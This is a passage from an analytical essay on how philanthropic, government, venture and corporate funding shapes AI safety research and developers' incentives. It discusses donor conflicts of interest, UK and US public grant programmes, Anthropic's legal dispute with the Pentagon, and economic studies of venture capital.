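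FTX had also bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares. In 2024 the administrators of the bankruptcy sold those shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion. Anthropic was able to keep the money FTX had paid because it had given something of value in return. The recipient of a gift has not, so a donation can be riskier for a developer than an investment if the funder goes bankrupt.

The collapse made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the foundation, now Coefficient Giving, has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30–40% of all tracked funding. That total may be unreliable, because the same article later gives $336 million as the foundation's spending on all causes since 2011, which is far too low. Still, the foundation has published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders", and in its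 2017 explanation of the OpenAI grant it wrote that it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but less so with its share of other grantees' budgets.

Redwood Research looks like an extreme example of dependence. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports, citing Redwood's tax filing, that the organization's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. Open Philanthropy had given it about $25 million in total.

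Redwood's revenue could have fallen this far without a donor withdrawing, because US charities generally record an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, even if the money is meant to last for several years. A single three-year grant promised in 2023 would raise revenue that year and add none in the next two. Redwood's remaining assets would also have covered more than two years of spending at the 2024 rate. The filing is better evidence that Redwood had few donors, since a group with hundreds of small donors would hardly ever see its revenue fall by 99.8% in a year.

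### Donors who own part of the industry

Many of the largest donors to AI safety also have money in AI companies. Tallinn and Moskovitz, for example, were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn also attends Anthropic's board meetings as an observer and backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given away $150 million since 2019. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. In 2017, before Anthropic existed, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI and an adviser to the foundation.

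Much more of the field's money could soon come from Anthropic's success. In January 2026 the company's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they did not name recipients. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* projects that the pledges could total $37.8 billion, based on the founders' reported stakes and the company's valuation at the time.

A pledge to give shares away doesn't remove a donor's interest in their price. If an evaluator's damaging report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the pledged money would shrink by $378 million on the newsletter's projection. That is more than the newsletter's estimate of everything Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety research. A founder who wants none of the money personally, and who thinks the donations will do a great deal of good, still has a reason to wish the report had never appeared. Like the managers in Weiss's example, such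 a founder could pressure a safety evaluator from entirely public-spirited motives.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top of OpenAI's structure, has the same interest on a larger scale. It owns about 22.5% of the company. At the $852 billion valuation that AP reported in May 2026, that stake is worth roughly $190 billion, about 1,400 times what donors gave OpenAI in its first four years, though those donors have no claim on it. In October 2025 the foundation announced that it would spend $25 billion, partly on making society more resilient to AI. The money for any safety research it funds will depend on the value of a company that the research might criticise.

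### Whether shared donors weaken criticism

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* raises the concern that organisations meant to check AI companies rely on money from those companies' shareholders. It gives the example of SaferAI, which rates twelve companies' safety practices on 65 criteria. Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on its methods. SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic consistently comes first in its ratings.

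But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, and it publishes its method and detailed criticisms. This is only weak evidence against capture, because a biased rater could lower every company's score and still rank its favourite first. An unbiased rater would also rank Anthropic first if Anthropic had the best practices. Having raters with no donors in common apply the same criteria would be a useful test. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had affected Coefficient Giving's grants either.

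A donor can also weaken criticism without influencing any published rating, by not funding the harshest critics. Nobody could detect this selection effect from the scores of groups that did get money. Coefficient Giving now looks for gaps in the field, recruits founders and helps them start organisations, so it has considerable power over which critics exist. But few people outside the leading AI companies and their circle know enough to judge this research, which limits how many independent funders and evaluators there could be. Tallinn was also giving money to AI safety before Anthropic existed, so his shares can't explain why he started.

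METR, which tests powerful models before release, has tried to solve the problem by raising money from several foundations outside the usual network. This makes it less dependent on any one donor, but it still relies on AI companies for access to their models. The companies give this access voluntarily, and one that dislikes METR's findings could withdraw it.

### A medical charity that earned royalties

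The US Cystic Fibrosis Foundation faced a similar conflict over drugs. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs, and it affects too few people to have interested most drug companies much. Around 2000 the foundation began paying a biotechnology company, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals soon bought, to search for treatments. The foundation paid about $150 million over the years in return for a right to royalties on any drug that resulted. The first, Kalydeco, reached the US market in 2012. In 2014 the foundation sold its royalty rights for $3.3 billion.

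This worked extremely well as a way of directing research. The foundation chose a problem that the market had neglected, paid for years of uncertain work and got back about 22 times its money to spend on the same disease. But Kalydeco cost around $300,000 per patient per year. The foundation represented people who needed a lower price, and until the sale it earned more when Vertex's revenue went up. Critics, including some doctors who treated the disease, thought this compromised the foundation. Its defenders could answer that the drug might not have existed without the deal.

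Selling the royalties largely ended the conflict, because the foundation's income no longer depended on Vertex's sales. Donors who own shares in AI companies could similarly sell them before funding anyone to evaluate those companies. They would give up any later rise in the price, which would leave them less money to spend on safety. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation also sold only after the drug had succeeded, by which time it had spent years with a stake in the company it was supposed to bargain with.

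## Government grants and government contracts

Governments rarely ask for royalties or shares when they pay for research, so they avoid the conflict that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had over the price of Kalydeco. But when a government buys a developer's products, it has legal powers that no other customer has.

### Grants, contracts, prizes and public compute

Researchers who win grants propose their own projects and normally keep the money if they do the work but the project fails. Under a contract, the agency can refuse to pay for a product or service that doesn't meet the specification. Public compute is time on chips that the state owns or rents. A prize rewards whoever reaches a stated goal or does best in a contest. In 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair software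 flaws.

Grant applicants have to propose something that reviewers will approve. Suppose three reviewers score proposals out of 10 and the agency funds the highest average. A careful extension of a known method that gets 8, 8 and 8 will beat a strange new idea that gets 10, 10 and 3, for an average of 7.7, even though two of the three reviewers preferred the new idea. Applicants who expect this will submit the careful extension.

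A contractor has to deliver what the agency wants to use. This can improve safety, since an army has strong reasons to want a model that doesn't leak secrets or fail under attack. But the army has less reason to pay for research on dangers that may appear only in much more capable systems.

A prize lets entrants choose their own methods, but most must pay for their own attempts, and the judges need something they can measure. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a very capable model has hidden goals, so the rules for a prize in that area would be hard to write. Public compute mainly helps academics and nonprofits, who often can't afford large experiments, but it doesn't pay their salaries.

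### Public money for AI safety

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get computing time, according to the UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. The institute describes £27 million as the total available. According to the project's own website, the first round awarded the whole amount, which would make the average grant about £450,000.

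AI companies supply part of this public fund. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI could therefore be partly funding a researcher whose results embarrass it. Because a government institute runs the competition, a company would find it hard to punish one researcher, but it could decline to fund the next round.

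*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that one of the grants went to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. The grant supports "Scientist AI", LawZero's plan for a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. LawZero started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. If its grant was within the usual limit of £1 million (about $1.3 million), LawZero still depends far more on philanthropy than on the British state.

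Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop AI whose safety in a particular job people could check mathematically. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* invited teams to work on the machine-learning part in 2026 and 2027. The winning team would have had to meet technical milestones and send light quarterly reports on progress and costs.

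ARIA then cancelled that part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected, so it now made more sense to build mathematical tools for the next generation of AI than to invest in specialised systems that would use them. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, moved £18 million from machine learning to the tools. It also judged that governments were less likely to agree in time on the checking procedure ARIA had hoped they would adopt. ARIA now aims to prove the programme's value in cybersecurity.

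Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf would probably approve, because ARIA stopped paying for an approach once its prospects had changed. But Manso's model suggests that teams that prepared bids for the cancelled work may be warier of ARIA's next ambitious call. ARIA limited the damage by leaving its existing contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged, as ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* notes. Although no investor was pressing for quick returns, the pace of frontier AI shortened the useful life of the original plan.

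In 2023, the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to define safety for a whole system and give mathematical or experimental evidence that their design achieved it. That requirement suits a system with one clear job, such as steering a car, better than a general-purpose model whose uses nobody can list in advance. A separate US pilot, the National AI Research Resource, has offered researchers computing time since 2024.

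All these sums are tiny compared with the cost of frontier development. The Alignment Project's £27 million would cover less than five hours of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

### Three studies of public research money

No study has measured what grants do to safety-focused AI developers. The best evidence comes from small energy companies, military suppliers and universities.

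In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing exactly how many awards there would be, so Howell could compare firms on either side of the cut-off. A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. It also increased the firm's patenting, weighted by citations, by at least 30%. The effects were strongest for firms that had trouble raising money elsewhere. Second-stage grants of about $1 million had much less effect.

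Howell argues that the early grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors whether a technology was practical. The government's endorsement seems to have mattered little. If AI grants work the same way, a public grant may bring a developer to venture investors sooner. A government that hoped to keep safety research free of investors' claims could end up exposing it to them. However, Howell measured patents, revenue and investment rather than safety, and only for firms near the cut-off for winning a grant.

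*Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2021) tested how much the wording of a government request matters. The US Air Force had traditionally asked small companies for specific technologies. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. The study again compared firms that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 5 percentage points, a large effect because fewer than one applicant in ten got any. Winners also patented more and were more likely to sell to the military outside the small-business programme. Winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on these outcomes, but it made a firm more likely to win another award of the same kind.

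The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence work, so some of the difference may come from who applied. Still, the result fits Manso's theory and the record of the Howard Hughes scientists. An agency that invited any idea for making AI safer would need reviewers who can recognise a good one, whereas the Air Force could ask its own units what they would use.

The third study, *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He, Howell and colleagues, 2023), followed researchers at 22 US universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding, usually for reasons unrelated to their own work. It compared changes in their output with changes among researchers whose fields escaped the cuts. Increased private funding made up part of the loss. The affected researchers published less, especially basic and high-quality work, and were less likely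 to start high-tech companies. They produced more patents, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality and more often belonged to private firms.

Babina and colleagues favour the explanation that companies pay for research whose results they can keep. Their design can't fully separate the effect of changing funders from the effect of losing money, because private funders replaced only part of the lost funding. But a shortage of money alone would probably reduce patents as well as publications, and patents rose. If companies replaced governments as funders of alignment research, the field might follow the same pattern, with more work on methods that sponsors can use in their own products and less work that anyone can build on. AI companies publish some of their safety research, so the shift could be smaller than in other fields.

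### The Pentagon contract

A grant agency that dislikes a project can stop funding it, but a government can go further as a customer, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

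That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

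On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Using the Act would have implied that national security required Claude, which is inconsistent with calling its maker a security risk.

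Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here". As of September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

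### The court rulings

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no proper chance to respond. The company also didn't fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. It can't see what the department asks Claude, and can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. Lin's ruling blocked the ban across the federal government and the boycott by contractors, but left the department free to buy from someone else.

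The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military procurement during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed, Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

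The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid its use in defence work, while the wider ban and boycott remain blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted on 20 November that the judges would probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still open in October.

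### The government's side

The government has a serious argument that elected officials should make military decisions. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a supplier that forbids lawful uses of its product takes some decisions away from elected officials. According to Michael, Anthropic said that the department would have to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If so, officers might have needed a company's permission in the middle of an attack. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. On that account, the Pentagon was objecting to a supplier having any veto over how it uses a product.

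Katsas's fear is also more plausible than it first looks. Anthropic can't change a model the department already has, but it trains every replacement and could build a refusal into the next one. But the department tests each new model before using it. Government lawyers also conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so they had to rely on a loss of trust in the company.

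These arguments are a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from a supplier it trusts more, but a much weaker reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in, say, its unrelated civilian business.

### How much leverage the state had

The contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, so losing the contract would have cost it roughly 0.2% of its income. The greater danger was that the government could damage Anthropic's other business. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This was Anthropic's own forecast, made to win a lawsuit, but the court noted that the government had not rebutted it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner switched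 to a competing model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can frighten away other customers as well as withdraw its own money, a risk that Anthropic now has to explain to its shareholders. Even under that threat, the company refused to drop its last two limits, which is one of the few examples of a developer risking a large and roughly known amount of revenue for a stated safety reason.

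Anthropic could probably refuse because it had many other customers and a product the government wanted. In April, after the designation, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly beginning to use its Mythos model. A small developer with the Pentagon as its main customer would have been in a much weaker position. Even Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, before Hegseth made any threat. Those concessions may be better evidence of a large customer's usual influence than the public fight that followed.

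The Pentagon can also influence the industry by choosing its suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal at about the time Anthropic lost its place. If defence money goes to developers that accept the government's terms, those with fewer restrictions will grow faster, even if the government makes no threats and no company changes its policy.

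The lesson for other developers depends partly on why the government acted. Its lawyers maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed, pointing out that the department had accepted the two limits for years and threatened the designation only after the dispute reached the press. If Lin is right, a developer that depends on the state may be able to keep its safety limits as long as it doesn't argue for them in public. Giving up that public argument would be a serious loss for companies that say part of their purpose is to warn people about AI. Thirty-eight people who work in AI told the court that the measures threatened to discourage professional debate about how the technology could go catastrophically wrong.

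## Venture capital

A venture fund owns part of the developer and has to sell that stake by a deadline. But unlike a government, it can't scare away the developer's other customers.

### How a venture fund works

Venture firms raise their funds from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, and a fund usually lasts ten years. Its managers can often extend that by up to three years if the investors agree, but then they have to sell the remaining holdings and pay out the proceeds. *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014) reports that managers are usually paid 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of the overall profit if returns exceed about 8% a year. Venture firms raise a new fund every three to five years, so they need some successes to show investors long before the current fund ends.

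Most of the investments fail. In Barrot's data on North American funds from 1980 to 2010, the average fund invested in 14 companies. About 64% of investments ended in a write-off, 22% in a sale to another company and 14% in a stock market listing. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) cites an estimate that 10% of venture investments produce 85% of the returns. It gives the example of Sequoia, which invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999. The stake was worth $4 billion, or 320 times as much, when Sequoia sold it in 2005.

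Venture funds normally buy preferred shares, which let them get their money back before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for 20% of a startup. If another company buys the startup for $8 million, the fund takes $5 million and everyone else shares $3 million. If the price is $1 billion, the fund gives up its priority and takes 20%, or $200 million. The fund gets the same $5 million at any price between $5 million and $25 million, so a modest success only returns its money.

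Funds also invest in instalments, known as rounds. They can make the next round depend on a milestone, and they can stop investing at each round. In Barrot's data, early-stage companies went through 25% more follow-on rounds than mature ones, and funds held them 36% longer before a sale or listing.

### Why a fund prefers the riskier of two equal bets

Suppose a fund has $100 million and puts $5 million into each of 20 startups, taking 20% of each in ordinary shares, for simplicity. If the startups play it safe, each will certainly be worth $50 million. If they take risks, each has a 1-in-20 chance of being worth $1 billion and will otherwise be worthless. Either way, each startup is worth $50 million on average, so the fund's stakes are worth an average of $200 million in total.

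The managers keep 20% of any profit. If the startups play safe, the profit is $100 million and the managers get $20 million. If the startups take risks and succeed or fail independently, the managers' pay depends on how many succeed.

| Startups that succeed | Chance | What the fund receives | Managers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | $0 | $0 |
| One | 37.7% | $200 million | $20 million |
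| Two | 18.9% | $400 million | $60 million |
| Three or more | 7.5% | $650 million on average | $110 million on average |

On average the managers get $27.2 million from the risky strategy, because they share in large profits but don't pay for losses. The extra $7.2 million comes at the outside investors' expense. The hurdle makes the safe strategy even less attractive to the managers. At 8% a year, $100 million grows to $216 million in ten years, so a fund that returned only $200 million at the end would earn them no share of the profit.

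Funding startups in stages also gives the outside investors a reason to favor risk. Suppose the fund can tell which startups will fail once they have spent half their money. It then pays the second $2.5 million only to the survivors, so a risky startup costs it about $2.6 million on average instead of $5 million. With the same $100 million, it could back about 38 risky startups, whose shares would together be worth $380 million on average. The option to stop funding has no value with the safe startups, because they never fail.

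A founder has only one company and faces a 95% chance of ending up with nothing. Many founders would rather have the safe $50 million, so their interests conflict with those of the funds even when neither is thinking about AI safety.

A financially risky investment can make the public safer. An unproven method for reading a model's goals, for example, might lose money but might also make AI much safer. But a fund can't lose more than it paid, however much harm a startup does. Suppose a startup skips six months of testing, which raises its chance of reaching $1 billion from 5% to 6% but adds a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to other people. The fund's 20% stake becomes worth $2 million more on average, while the public's expected loss rises by $100 million. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation would make the fund somewhat more careful, but the startup could go bankrupt long before it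 had paid for the damage.

### Deadlines and companies with nothing to sell

The argument that venture capital speeds developers up and leaves slow safety work short of resources has four premises: funds avoid companies they can't sell before the fund's term ends, companies neglect research that takes a long time to produce returns, funding in rounds discourages experiments, and investors have enough power over managers to impose their preferences.

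Barrot tested whether deadlines affect which companies funds choose, using the fact that a fund's remaining life shrinks on a fixed schedule regardless of which startups are looking for money. Across 3,435 funds and 46,673 investments, funds more than three years old chose companies that were 3.5 years older than those chosen by newer funds. These companies had been through 0.5 more funding rounds on average and were 9 percentage points less likely to be at an early stage. The pattern held when Barrot compared the same fund at different ages. It didn't appear in corporate funds and others without a fixed life, which makes it more likely that the deadline was the cause.

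Companies backed by funds with more time left also increased their patenting more. The published version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* confirms this result, but it doesn't show that the funds made these companies more inventive. Barrot points out that the funds may have picked companies at an age when patenting grows quickly. The study is strong evidence about which companies get money, but much weaker evidence about how investors treat them afterwards.

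In theory a deadline shouldn't matter even for that, because a fund that runs out of time can sell its stake in an unfinished company at a fair price, provided buyers can tell what the company is worth. That is hard to tell when research is secret, yet investors have bought into Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, on very little public information. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), and the next year its valuation reached about $30 billion. In July 2026 it still had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon. The first investors had made roughly six times their money on paper, though the company had no product, and they could in principle sell their shares to later investors, as the administrators of FTX's bankruptcy did with its stake in Anthropic.

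It isn't clear how long this patience will last. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which expects the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, without saying who thought so. It also reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said SSI would launch its first model within days, but no launch seems to have followed.

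A commercial launch could break Sutskever's promise to sell nothing until his company had built a safe system smarter than people. If investors did push for a launch after two years, they waited much less time than a venture fund usually lasts. But asking a company that has raised $7 billion for signs of progress is very different from asking it to skip a safety test. Sutskever may also have his own reasons for releasing a model.

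### Research that pays off late

The premise that companies neglect slow research has better evidence, though it comes from medicine. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) examines cancer trials registered from 1973 to 2011. To sell a cancer drug, a company usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. This takes much more time when the patients would have survived for years anyway. For example, a private company funded a 3-year trial for advanced prostate cancer, while the US National Cancer Institute funded an 18-year trial for prostate cancer that hadn't spread.

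Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10% of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients whose cancer was still confined to one place, about 70% of whom survived five years. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting roughly for years of life lost made little difference to the pattern.

These counts could just mean that late-stage cancer offers more promising research, so Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which regulators accept evidence that appears sooner than a change in survival. Among those cancers, the ones with longer survival didn't get less research. They also found that long trials deterred private funders significantly more than public ones. The approvals of all six drugs for preventing cancer relied on either a quicker measure or publicly funded trials. They estimate that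 among Americans diagnosed in 2003, the delays led to the loss of around 890,000 years of life, worth about $89 billion.

The study is good evidence that private funders avoid slow research even when it is valuable. It covers private funding in general, so it is only indirect evidence about venture funds. It also can't separate impatience from the effect of patents, which often start running when a company invents a drug and may have little time left when the drug reaches the market. AI developers depend less on patents than drug companies do, so the effect in AI could be smaller.

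Investors would find it easier to fund AI safety research if a test could show within months whether a method would still work on much more capable systems. No one has a reliable test of this kind, and an unreliable one would be worse than none if developers started building systems to pass it.

Some safety research already has customers. Goodfire, an interpretability company, sells tools for inspecting and adjusting what happens inside AI models. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million funding round in April 2025, and Anthropic also invested. A customer might pay for these tools to fix a recurring mistake in its model. The same tools might one day help researchers find a model's hidden goal, so here the investors' interest matches the public's.

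However, they coincide only as far as customers will pay. A project that would help a bank explain its model's decisions next year is easier to justify to an investor than one that might detect deception in systems that don't exist yet. That could pull a company like Goodfire towards problems that customers will pay to solve, much as private funding pulled university researchers towards patents in the study by Babina and colleagues. This is a prediction, and Goodfire may well find that the two projects need the same basic science.

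### Payment in rounds, and what happens in a boom

Manso's model and Tian and Wang's results both suggest that a startup that needs a new funding round every year or two has good reason to avoid experiments that might fail just before the money runs out. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf object that cutting off failures quickly also lets investors afford a risky portfolio, as the example of the 38 startups shows.

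Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much money is available. In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tracked 12,285 US startups from their first venture funding, between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. Overall, 27% went bankrupt. Those first funded in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, which fits the popular idea that investors get careless in a boom.

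Startups funded in hot markets were more likely to fail completely, but those that reached a stock market listing were worth more on their first day than startups from quieter periods. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. This suggests that investors had taken bigger risks, since carelessness alone should have made the successes worse too. The most experienced investors changed their behaviour the most. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets everything that would have been funded before still gets money, "plus new, more radical things".

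Booms might happen when there are more radical ideas to fund. To account for this, the study used the money raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into buyouts and venture capital together, so a good period for buyout funds brings more money to venture funds, whatever ideas startups have at the time. The result held, but the test assumes that buyout fundraising doesn't predict a wave of riskier ideas or a greater appetite for risk one to two years later, which is plausible but hard to prove.

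Barrot similarly finds that a fund's age has less effect on its choices when markets are hot. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, adds that booms can change both the terms of investment and the kinds of companies that get it. During a boom, a founder with several offers can turn down an investor who insists on a quick launch.

Safe Superintelligence would probably have struggled to raise billions in a quiet market. The AI boom may therefore have made slow safety work easier to fund, contrary to the usual worry about venture money. But the boom has also funded many of the rivals that safety-focused developers feel they have to keep up with, so its net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

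Slow research is in danger when the boom ends. In their work on financing risk, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that a shortage of later funding does the most harm to ventures with the most uncertain prospects. A startup can protect itself by raising more money at the beginning, but this makes it harder for investors to cut off funding if the research goes badly. Safe Superintelligence has done something like this, raising $7 billion for a staff of just over 50, according to Globes. Most safety startups can't raise nearly that much.

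### What venture investors are known to have done

Weiss notes that founders, investors or both control an ordinary startup. Founders can avoid a conflict over safety by choosing investors who share their aims, as Anthropic did with Tallinn and Moskovitz in its first round. Such investors might accept a delay that an ordinary fund would resist, because they care about the reason for it.

But sympathetic investors have less say as a company grows. An investor who owns 20% after the first round is left with 8.9% if the company then sells new shares that make up 15% of it in each of five more rounds. Anthropic had to raise far more than its first backers provided, and ordinary venture firms supplied some of it. According to *Anthropic ends its first week worth $1.6tn as VCs count $25bn stakes* (Dina, 2026), Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners each held about $25 billion of Anthropic's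 shares at its November 2026 listing price. Bessemer Venture Partners held about $10 billion.

Menlo's Matt Murphy said the firm's job is "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments". Venture firms owe this to their outside investors, but it doesn't mean Menlo ever asked Anthropic to take a risk with safety. Investors at Bessemer warned in an April 2024 memo that they could lose some or all of their money if Anthropic missed its targets. That risk gave them a reason to want the targets met, but Dina doesn't report that they pressured the company.

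Anthropic went from its founding to a listing in less than six years, well within the life of a venture fund. Its investors tolerated billions of dollars in losses, but revenue was growing extremely fast. Nobody knows how they would have treated the company if it had held back its models for two years and fallen behind, so its history does not show whether venture funding is compatible with expensive caution.

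There appears to be no public record of a venture investor telling an AI developer to skip a safety test, shorten an evaluation or cut its safety staff. Investors pressed for Altman's return during OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, but that dispute was about who would run the company. The report of pressure on Safe Superintelligence has no named source and concerns a product launch. Other claims about venture investors' influence on safety are inferred from what funds stand to gain and from how investors behave in other industries.

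The inference is still reasonable. Board discussions are private, and a founder who expects to need another round can drop a slow project before any investor complains. There is even less evidence of founders whose plans were too slow to attract money. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from challenging Musk. Their admission is unusually direct evidence of how this can work, and it became public only because Musk sued.

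## Strategic corporate investors

A strategic investor invests in a developer partly to help its own business, so it can benefit even if its shares never gain value, whereas a venture fund makes money only if they do. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, for example, gave Microsoft a chatbot for its search engine Bing, models to sell through its cloud service Azure and a huge customer for its data centres.

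### What strategic investors want

Companies' venture arms invested more than $70 billion in startups in 2020 and accounted for a quarter of all venture deals, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Strebulaev and Wang interviewed senior staff at 74 of these units, about 78% of those active at S&P 500 companies, for *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital*. Weiss, citing their survey, argues that large technology companies usually care less about financial returns from AI startups than about early access to technology and talent, new markets for their own products and information about possible partners. A strategic investor may also want the first chance to buy a startup, or want to keep its technology away from a rival.

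These aims change what an investor gains from an early launch. Suppose a software company and a venture fund each own 10% of a developer. Launching a new model six months early would raise the developer's value by $200 million, so each investor would gain $20 million. But the software company also sells products that use the model, and the early launch would add $500 million to its profits from them. It would gain $520 million in all, 26 times as much as the fund. Limiting what its shares can earn would barely reduce its incentive to favor an early launch.

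A strategic investor can be more patient than a venture fund because it usually has no outside investors to repay by a fixed date. In a survey by Global Corporate Venturing (2018), 77% of corporate investors said they invested directly from the company's balance sheet. This fits Barrot's finding that ordinary venture funds turn to older companies as the funds age, but corporate funds don't. However, a corporate investor stays patient only while its parent company remains interested. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*, a third of all active corporate venture units closed or stopped investing within three years.

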